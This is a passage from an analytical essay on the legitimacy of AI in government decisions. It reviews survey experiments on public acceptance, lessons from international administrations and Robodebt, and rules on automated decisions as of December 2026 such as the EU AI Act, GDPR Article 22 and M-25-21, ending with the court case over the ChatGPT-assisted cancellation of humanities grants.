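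*Algorithmic governance* (2025), a study from Åbo Akademi University in Finland, used an experiment to compare how 842 top-level public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens viewed automated decisions in child protection, where a mistake can separate a family or leave a child in danger. Both groups thought the decisions more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when a human had discretion over the outcome, but both safeguards had larger effects on the administrators. Officials who judge by their own reactions may therefore overestimate how much such safeguards will reassure the public.

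In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), people who had used AI in a group decision similarly wanted it to collect and summarise views but not to make the final decision, especially when much was at stake. They had described their experiences to an AI interviewer, and software then extracted and displayed the relevant parts. Many found the interviewer easier to talk to than a person who might judge them, but some feared that AI would distort what they had said, and one wanted to check the summaries against the transcripts.

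### Changing the result

The budget experiment kept the result the same, so it couldn't show whether a better result would have made up for the algorithm's disadvantage. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) varied the quality of the results in three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*.

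The British study had 1,462 participants, about half of whom were claiming Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. Half of the participants answered for themselves. They compared a public servant, who took four weeks to decide a claim, with an AI program that was up to three weeks faster but wrongly rejected up to 20% more claims. Each person rated 20 combinations of speed and error.

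Accuracy had the largest effect on participants' choices, with a standardised coefficient of 0.44, against 0.34 for speed. On average, they would accept a rise of five percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved, compared with 2.4 points in a separate representative sample of Americans. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. A one-point rise in wrongful rejections reduced a program's appeal about five times as much as a one-point gain in speed increased it.

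Dong and colleagues also told some of the British participants that claimants who thought a rejection unfair could ask for redress. The participants believed this, but it hardly changed their preferences. The coefficient for the offer of redress was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07), so the true effect could be zero.

When the program was just as fast and accurate as the public servant, people still leaned towards the human, averaging 45.4 on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). An outcome-based theory does not explain this preference. But the preference is weak, and some respondents may have doubted that the program would perform as described.

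Claimants were warier of AI than non-claimants, by an average of 5.9 points in the American sample and 5.7 in the British one. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were to let AI decide. In Britain they were off by 4.2 points, even though they could earn money by guessing correctly. A government that polls the whole population about using AI in a benefits system could therefore find majority support and miss the doubts of the people who depend on the benefits.

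Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) varied both the result and the explanation in *AI Resource Allocation*. They told 929 people in Germany that they were testing an AI system that would allocate work tasks, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences, waited for other people who did not exist, and received the option they wanted in two of the four cases. One group got no explanation, another got a short account of the factors the system had considered, and a third got a technical description with a diagram of a neural network.

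Getting what they wanted was the strongest single influence on whether participants thought the process was fair, trusted the system, accepted its decision and would use it again. The explanations made no difference on average, and they did not soften disappointment, although the researchers had expected a short explanation to help most when people lost. The researchers report the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect. The factor for the outcome's influence on how fair people thought the process was came to about 10 to the power of 153. That leaves no doubt that the effect exists, but a Bayes factor does not measure its size.

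In a smaller experiment, reported in *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) assigned university course topics to 329 participants by the same process, but told some that a lecturer had chosen and others that an AI had. Participants' reactions depended on whether they got a topic they wanted, not on who they thought had chosen it.

These findings support outcome-based theories less strongly than they seem to, because a result that favours someone isn't necessarily a good one. A parent may call a system fair because it gave her child a kindergarten place, even if another child needed the place more. Raz's test is whether an authority helps people act on the reasons they have, which often include reasons to let somebody else go first. The two German experiments mostly measured self-interest. The welfare experiment comes closer to testing the theory because its participants,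 many of whom had no claim of their own, judged error rates that would affect every applicant.

### Losing the right to object

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that procedure matters a great deal. They showed 1,198 people in Britain short texts about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some texts described officials doing the work. Others described AI doing it and listed the advantages. The rest listed the same advantages and added one of three drawbacks: the government would come to depend on the system, people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

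Reading only about AI's benefits raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, or by 0.36 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average.) But the same texts made people feel they were losing control over government decisions. On a seven-point scale, that feeling rose from 4.14 with human officials to about 4.50 when people read only about AI's benefits. It reached 5.36 when they read that they might be unable to challenge decisions, and 5.43 when they read about either of the other two drawbacks.

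Compared with the human version, the text about contesting decisions raised the sense of lost control by 0.84 standard deviations, a large effect for one paragraph. Reading about any of the three drawbacks also lowered trust in government below its level under human officials, even though respondents had read about the benefits too. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

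This seems to conflict with the welfare experiment, in which a right to redress made almost no difference. Perhaps people assume that they can appeal against an official decision, so telling them they can adds little, while telling them they can't takes away something they had counted on. Neither team tested this explanation by comparing both messages. The teams also asked different questions. Dong and colleagues asked who should decide a claim, while Wuttke and colleagues asked how people felt about their government.

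Respondents also read about these drawbacks only in AI systems. None read about a human welfare office that gave no reasons and heard no appeals, though such offices exist. The ratings may therefore show that people dislike unaccountable government, whether humans or AI make the decisions.

Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin, who had studied public decisions in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, also studied decisions made by companies. They found that offering an appeal could make a company's algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, while notices and impact statements generally did not. The difference makes sense because an appeal, unlike a notice, can change the decision. This may also help explain why the German participants were unmoved by an account of how the system had reached a decision they could not change.

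### Is the result really stronger?

In the experiments that varied both the result and the procedure, the published effect of the result was clearly larger. In the British welfare study, the coefficient for accuracy was about fifteen times the one for redress. But the size of an effect depends on how far the researchers move each factor, and raising the error rate by 20 percentage points is a much bigger change than including a sentence about redress. If the AI had made only 1% more errors and redress had been compared with a ban on all appeals, redress might have had the larger effect.

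Both designs probably also exaggerate the advantage of results over procedure, because people notice what changes. Each British participant saw the speed and error rate change from one comparison to the next, while the information about redress stayed the same. In the German allocation experiment, every participant experienced both good and bad results but only one level of explanation. This bias is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

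Reading about a procedure is also different from going through one. The Chicagoans Tyler studied, who cared more about fair treatment than about winning, had dealt with police officers and courts. Nobody in these experiments got a hearing, and seeing a diagram of a neural network doesn't give people a comparable experience of how they are treated.

Most of the experiments replace an unelected public servant or lecturer with software. Only the budget experiment took a decision away from politicians and gave it to an algorithm alone, and the algorithm did worse on every measure. People may care little whether a clerk or a program processes a form and still want elected politicians to divide the budget. The evidence that they want politicians to decide the budget comes from one unrepresentative German sample from 2019.

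### Where people prefer the machine

Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, ran an online experiment on redistributing money and found that most participants preferred an algorithmic decision-maker to a human one. The participants nevertheless rated the decisions that humans made more favourably. People who prefer an algorithm in advance may therefore still be less satisfied with its decisions.

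According to Lünich and colleagues, Waldman and Martin found that mistakes by humans reduced perceived legitimacy more than mistakes by algorithms did. Other researchers have found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a bad choice, so whether people forgive software more easily than humans probably depends on the setting.

People who distrust politicians have an obvious reason to welcome AI in government. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports on an online survey of 1,052 people in 68 countries, in which 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. This comparison favors chatbots, because people choose their own and chatbots have no power over them, such as the power to raise taxes. Only 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives, and even they may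 not want it to hold power.

In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel hypothesize that people in the United States will prefer officials from their own party to AI, but will be more willing to hand decisions to AI when the other party is in charge. Such consent would be fragile, because each party's supporters would become less willing to accept AI decisions when their party won an election and more willing when it lost.

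In the German wind experiment, people who distrusted politicians gave lower ratings to both arrangements, including the AI-supported one, perhaps because officials made the final decision in each.

AI can also lower people's opinion of human officials. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes research in which thinking about AI decisions made people more aware of human bias. Professor Stoeckel, one of the researchers, said the comparison could make people more open to AI in some contexts, though they would not necessarily always prefer it. If he is right, a government could lose some legitimacy before it automates anything, just because a plausible alternative exists.

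### Hypothetical decisions and single ratings

Almost nobody in these experiments stood to lose a real benefit or kindergarten place, so most participants could only imagine how they would react to a refusal. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv came closer to real stakes in an experiment summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). In February 2023 they recruited American online workers and told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had assigned them to a task paying $3 or to one paying $1. Several days later, about 1,500 of them answered a seemingly unrelated survey about AI in public policy.

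Workers who thought an algorithm had assigned their jobs were less satisfied and put in less effort. But the experience didn't change their views on government use of AI, whether they got the better job or the worse one. In the German experiments, by contrast, a good result made people think better of the system that produced it. The two findings are compatible if people judge each system separately. If they do, a popular tax assistant may not increase support for automated parole decisions.

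Reading expert comments about AI did change some of the workers' views. Workers who read mostly positive comments as part of the task became 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who read mostly negative comments became 8 points less likely. The comments had little effect on views about parole and other punishments, where support for AI was lowest to begin with.

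Wording can change answers just as easily. Lünich and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. Yet when their own respondents read about a system that proposed sites for wind turbines, they considered its process as fair as the human one. A general question may make people imagine an AI running the government rather than a tool with a narrow task. The descriptions given to respondents can also be loaded. In their budget text, Starke and Lünich mentioned using all available data to deliver optimal results but did not define "optimal", so respondents had to decide whether to trust an unstated goal.

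British respondents spent as little as 30 seconds on a short text about tax or bail, and their trust in the whole national government rose by half a point. An increase that quick may disappear within a day. Some respondents may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

Many respondents were judging systems they had never used. The budget and wind experiments both took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The wind experiment was published in 2026, but its answers date from 2022. A few months after the release, only 15% of Margalit and Raviv's workers were familiar with ChatGPT. People who now use AI every day might be more relaxed about it, or more aware of its mistakes.

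The biggest gap in the evidence is how acceptance changes over time, because each respondent typically rates a system once, within minutes of hearing about it. A single survey in Kosovo in late 2002 would have shown that the UN mission was popular but missed the later collapse in its support.

Wuttke and colleagues predict something similar for AI and call it "failure by success". Early gains in efficiency would encourage governments to automate more, until people noticed how much control they had lost. Their experiment approximates this by telling people about the drawbacks all at once. In practice, people might learn of them gradually over several years and get used to them, or a scandal might make them widely known within a week. Testing the prediction would require following the same people for years while a real system decided their claims, and repeatedly asking them about its results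 and its right to decide.

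## Which lessons carry over to AI in public administration

Unlike the experiments, the record of the international administrations shows how acceptance changed over years under the same unelected authority. How far that record can guide the use of AI depends on how closely the authority of AI systems resembles that of the administrations.

### How close is the comparison?

International administrations and public agencies that use AI both claim authority from expertise. The outsiders who ran the Saar or Kosovo were supposed to be competent and impartial, and an agency that automates its decisions usually promises speed and consistency. The agency can check its claim by testing the software on old cases before using it, but Vieira de Mello's staff in East Timor were generalists whom nobody could try out beforehand.

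People have little direct control over international administrators or AI systems that govern them. Kosovars couldn't remove the Special Representative, for example, and benefit claimants can't remove a formula. Both groups may also struggle to contest the reasons for a decision. Abiri argues that AI can be opaque because some models are too complex for people to follow or because some companies keep their models' workings secret. Only the secrecy has a close parallel in the internationally administered territories. The Saar commissioners could have answered the Advisory Council's written questions if they had wanted to, but a willing agency may still be unable to explain a large model's output.

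The least obvious similarity is dependence on an outside organization. The UN mission in Kosovo answered to the Security Council as well as to Kosovo, and it put the Council first in the dispute over border pasture. An agency that rents a language model depends on a company with other customers, and the company may change the model to suit them. Benefit decisions could then change without any official deciding that they should. Agencies can reduce this dependence by running a model whose weights they can download. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can also let them process sensitive data that they could not give to a proprietary service.

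### Where the comparison breaks down

An elected government usually chooses the AI and can switch it off, whereas no vote in Bosnia could have closed the High Representative's office. The most direct lesson of the territories, that people turn against rulers they did not elect, therefore applies less to software in a ministry, which operates under the ministry's electoral mandate. The lesson still applies somewhat to groups too small to sway an election. Robodebt's victims could vote, and the scheme still ran for more than four years. An AI system also becomes harder to switch off once the agency has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

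Domestic automation involves no foreign ruler or disputed statehood, so the Saar plebiscite offers almost no lessons for it, and much of the anger in Kosovo over its unsettled status doesn't carry over either. The Saar parties' complaints about a council that could only advise are more relevant, because the parties kept complaining even under foreign commissioners they liked. Nationalism could return if a state came to rely on a foreign company's model for its courts or welfare system, but none of the cases tests that.

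Software can be copied across a whole state, so the missions' problems with recruiting qualified people are a poor guide to AI. So is the success of Brčko, where a supervisor had only one small district to run. Copying also repeats any mistake everywhere the software is used. Robodebt applied the same faulty income averaging across Australia, whereas a harsh district administrator harms only one district. A correction can spread just as fast if somebody notices the fault.

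Finally, software cannot resign or suffer punishment. Two officials in Kosovo resigned over the deaths at the 2007 protest, and approval of the Special Representative's office recovered under a new appointee. An agency can replace a model, but that is unlikely to satisfy people who want somebody to take the blame. The lesson that replacing officials can restore goodwill applies to the people who run the software, if the public knows who they are.

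"AI" also covers too many kinds of system for one set of lessons to apply to all of them. Rystrøm and colleagues divide government systems into five types: hand-coded rules, models simple enough to inspect, "black-box" models, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and agents that carry out tasks. In their sample of public administration research, 41% of papers drew more general conclusions than the system they had studied could support. Robodebt's formula was hand-coded, and anyone shown it could find the error by hand. A claimant refused by a language model might have no such error to find, so decisions by newer systems will probably be harder to contest than those in the Australian case. Readable rules can still be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which could deny benefits to women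 on maternity leave.

### Six threats and no single remedy

In *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022) identify six threats that algorithms pose to a government's legitimacy. They sort these into threats to input, throughput and output legitimacy, the three types that Scharpf and Schmidt distinguished, and match them with institutional responses, including legal structures, civic participation and closer monitoring of the systems. They conclude that a government needs several mechanisms, calibrated to the threats it faces.

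The English and Australian cases show why it matters that the response matches the failure. Each row lists a failure, a response that addresses it, and one that would not.

| Type of legitimacy | Failure | Response that addresses it | Response that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Robodebt replaced parliament's benefit rules with an average | A statute that settles the method | A better formula that officials choose alone |
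| Throughput | English students saw the model's details only on results day | Early publication and a real appeal | Higher national accuracy |
| Output | Robodebt produced false debts | Tests against fortnightly pay records | A public consultation on its aims |

One system can fail in all three ways, as Robodebt did. Fixing only the failure that is easiest to measure, usually inaccuracy, may leave the others in place. The response should also be proportionate to the stakes, so an agency doesn't need an act of parliament to sort its post with software.

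### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject, but its main rules for government do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems in fields that include education, migration and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) records that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. The regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in these fields and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

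One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by the last update. Older systems intended for public authorities have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, under the text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment did little except give Brussels more time.

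| Rules | What they reach | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI systems in listed fields | Apply from December 2027; older public-sector systems by August 2030 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions about people made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly serious effects | In force since 2018 |
| Italy's Law 132/2025 | AI generally, with an article on public administration | In force since October 2025 |
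| US memorandum M-25-21 | "High-impact" AI in federal agencies | Issued April 2025; agencies had a year to apply its safeguards |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal systems that make or support administrative decisions | In force since 2019 |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Canadian directive both cover simple formulas as well as AI, but the AI Act may not cover simple formulas. Iorio (2026) notes in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* that the Act's definition of an AI system depends on a capacity for inference. Dividing a year's income by 26 involves no inference, so a European Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act.

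### Authorisation in law

The High Representative in Bosnia based his Bonn powers on his own reading of his mandate, which a council approved, and Bosnians were still disputing those powers 25 years later. A clear statute can prevent a similar dispute over software. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a public authority may make fully automated decisions with legal effects if a law authorises them and protects the people affected. The article's other two grounds, a contract and explicit consent, seldom fit government.

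Iorio explains that an administrative decision in Italy is lawful only if the law gave the authority the power to make it. This principle predates AI. In judgment 2270 of 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted algorithms as a way to make administration more efficient. Italian courts treat the rule inside the software as a general administrative rule, which must be transparent, reasonable and proportionate like any other. The Albanian court's principle that using AI cannot change who holds public power is consistent with the Italian approach.

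A statute can easily be too broad to help. Australian law already let computers make welfare decisions, but that didn't make income averaging lawful. Legislators would have to settle the questions that determine who loses, such as how many honest claims the agency may stop to catch more fraud. They have a strong reason to avoid such questions, since any answer will anger somebody. A figure written into law may also be out of date once the supplier replaces the model.

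American guidance has the opposite weakness. M-25-21 is an instruction from the White House budget office, so the government can revise it quickly but can also withdraw protections without asking Congress. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that the Biden administration had issued a year earlier.

### A date for renewal

The UN mission in Eastern Slavonia had a mandate that would expire unless the Security Council renewed it, and the mission left on schedule. The mission in Kosovo continues until the Council decides to close it. Authorisation for an AI system could follow the Slavonian rule and lapse after, say, three years unless the legislature renews it after reviewing the system's error and appeal figures.

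None of the five sets of rules appears to require this. The AI Act comes closest, in the text that Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Before first using most high-risk systems, a public body must assess their effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how long and how often the body intends to use the system, and the body must update it when the facts change. But the article doesn't stop the body from naming a very long period. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI if it doesn't meet the required safeguards, but doesn't set a date for stopping.

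A renewal date costs money, because suppliers may charge more for a contract that could end early and the agency has to keep enough trained staff to take the work back. Without those staff, the legislature will renew regardless of what the figures show, because otherwise nobody would get paid. In a mild example of the same problem, legislators moved the AI Act's deadline because the standards meant to support it didn't exist.

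The territorial evidence for this safeguard is also mixed. Resistance faded in Brčko even though there was no end date. But people may have put up with some administrators because they knew those administrators would leave, and a permanent benefits system can't count on that patience.

### A share in the decisions

Local people on the Saar's Advisory Council and East Timor's first consultative council could advise but not decide, and both councils lost the respect of their own members. In Kosovo, approval of the Special Representative rose when Jessen-Petersen, who held the post, handed over powers faster. The evidence therefore favours giving the people affected by an AI system some real control over it, such as a vote on its settings.

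Current rules mostly don't go that far. The AI Act's rights assessment must list the groups a system is likely to affect, but the article doesn't require the agency to consult them. Under M-25-21, agencies are to seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate. Italian law goes further in individual cases, though it gives people no say over the formula. Since 1990, people have been able to find out when an administrative procedure that concerns them begins and take part in it, and Iorio writes that this applies to automated procedures too.

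Abiri's principle of "integration" would have AI rules made by bodies that people already regard as authoritative. A parliament or an elected council has that standing, but it represents everyone, and Dong and colleagues found that people outside the benefits system misjudge what claimants will accept. An agency could add a panel of claimants that can block changes to the error settings. But panels are slow, and organised groups can capture them. Their members also need to see who would lose under each option, which Ofqual's consultation didn't show.

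### Review that can change the outcome

Kosovo's Human Rights Advisory Panel could find that the UN had violated people's rights but could not make it compensate them. Reviewers of automated decisions need the power to reverse those decisions and access to what they must check.

In 2017 Italy's education ministry used an algorithm from a private company to assign thousands of teachers to schools. It malfunctioned and ranked some teachers above others with better scores. The ministry refused to release the software, arguing that it was source code protected by intellectual property rights and not an administrative act. The teachers went to court and won access, because the software had in effect carried out the procedure. In judgment 8472 of 2019, the Council of State held that the logic of such decisions must always be intelligible. Iorio adds that source code alone doesn't make the logic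 intelligible, so agencies should prefer open-source tools and explain them in advance. The problem is harder where officials have discretion. The court cautiously allowed algorithms in such decisions too, in judgment 881 of 2020, but Iorio doubts that a learning system can replace an official's sense of what is reasonable.

Many rules rely on a human reviewer. Canada's directive ranks systems by impact and requires a human to make the final decision at the top two of its four levels. M-25-21 calls for timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The AI Act requires the overseers of a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to override its output, and the system's design must help them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

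Awareness may not be enough. An official who must clear 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means writing reasons and accepting the blame if the machine was right. The official will soon approve nearly everything, and their sign-off will not be an effective check. For biometric identification, the Act requires two people to confirm each match, with exceptions for policing and border control, but both can still defer to the system if they are hurried.

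Reviewers may rarely overrule the software because it is usually right or because they fail to catch its errors. An agency can find out which by planting errors. If it mixes 100 recommendations that it knows to be wrong in with the real ones and reviewers catch only 20, the review isn't working, even if their training records are in order. The test takes staff time, and the agency has to make sure that no planted error reaches a real claimant.

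The nominal reviewer also creates a legal loophole, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions made *solely* by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. An agency whose officials nearly always follow a system's output would be unwise to assume that their signatures exempt it from Article 22.

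Even genuine review of single cases can leave a bad rule in place, as happened with the tribunal rulings on Robodebt. Abiri argues that remedies should fix "both outcomes and rules". A tribunal that found a fault in the formula could then suspend it for everyone, but one mistaken ruling could halt payments across a country.

### An official who answers

Kosovo's Special Representative was a public figure but had legal immunity, so knowing his name didn't help anyone sue him. A named official is useful only if somebody can question and remove her. Italy's Law 132/2025 states the principle most clearly, allowing AI to support administrative work but keeping the human decision-maker solely responsible for the decision. Albania's decree similarly made the prime minister responsible for Diella.

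Responsibility is harder to assign in practice than on paper because, as Rystrøm and colleagues describe, it could fall on the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the company that built it. Supervision in the EU can be divided in a similar way. Under the July regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026), the EU's AI Office generally supervises a system when one company or group makes both it and the general-purpose model underneath. National authorities remain responsible for most agencies that use such a system. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier may therefore answer to different supervisors, and each can blame the other.

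Naming a junior caseworker would be the worst solution, because she would take the blame for software that she could not inspect or stop. The person named should be senior enough to switch the system off, and should have to explain its errors in public to legislators. But capable people may refuse the job, or protect themselves by turning down useful tools. Seniority also does not guarantee restraint, since ministers and department heads were in charge of Robodebt throughout.

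### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities, which Congress created to foster research, cancelled some 1,400 grants worth more than $100 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office President Trump set up to cut spending, had recommended the cancellations. According to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a university account of the case, officials used ChatGPT to identify grants that dealt with race, sex or ethnicity, especially those awarded under President Biden. The endowment's acting chair, Michael McDonald, cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates.

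Scholarly associations sued over DOGE's cancellation of humanities grants. In 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, as PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports. She also found that DOGE had no lawful authority to cancel the grants.

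The most important missing safeguard was authorisation. A general statute allowing agencies to use AI would not have provided it, because DOGE had no power to cancel grants, with or without AI. A renewal date would not have helped, because the cancellations were a single sweep rather than the work of a standing system. M-25-21 did not help either, because it was issued only that month and gave agencies a year to comply.

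Giving grant-holders a chance to reply before the cancellations might have saved a project that ChatGPT had misread, but it would not have helped a historian whose work really was about race, because the officials were looking for such work. Independent review could change the outcome, and it could address the reason for the cancellations, whereas the Australian tribunals had dealt with one case at a time. But the ruling came only the following year, and it took national associations to obtain it.

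The case also had a named official, McDonald, who cancelled the grants. The judge still had to rule on DOGE's authority, which suggests that McDonald's formal role did not settle who had really decided. An official who approves a list that others drew up with a chatbot is in much the same position as the reviewer with two minutes per case.

A more accurate model would not have made the grant cancellations more legitimate. Choosing which grants to cancel by viewpoint was unconstitutional, so better screening would only have found more grants to cancel unlawfully. The court's objections would also have applied if officials had drawn up a similar list with a keyword search.
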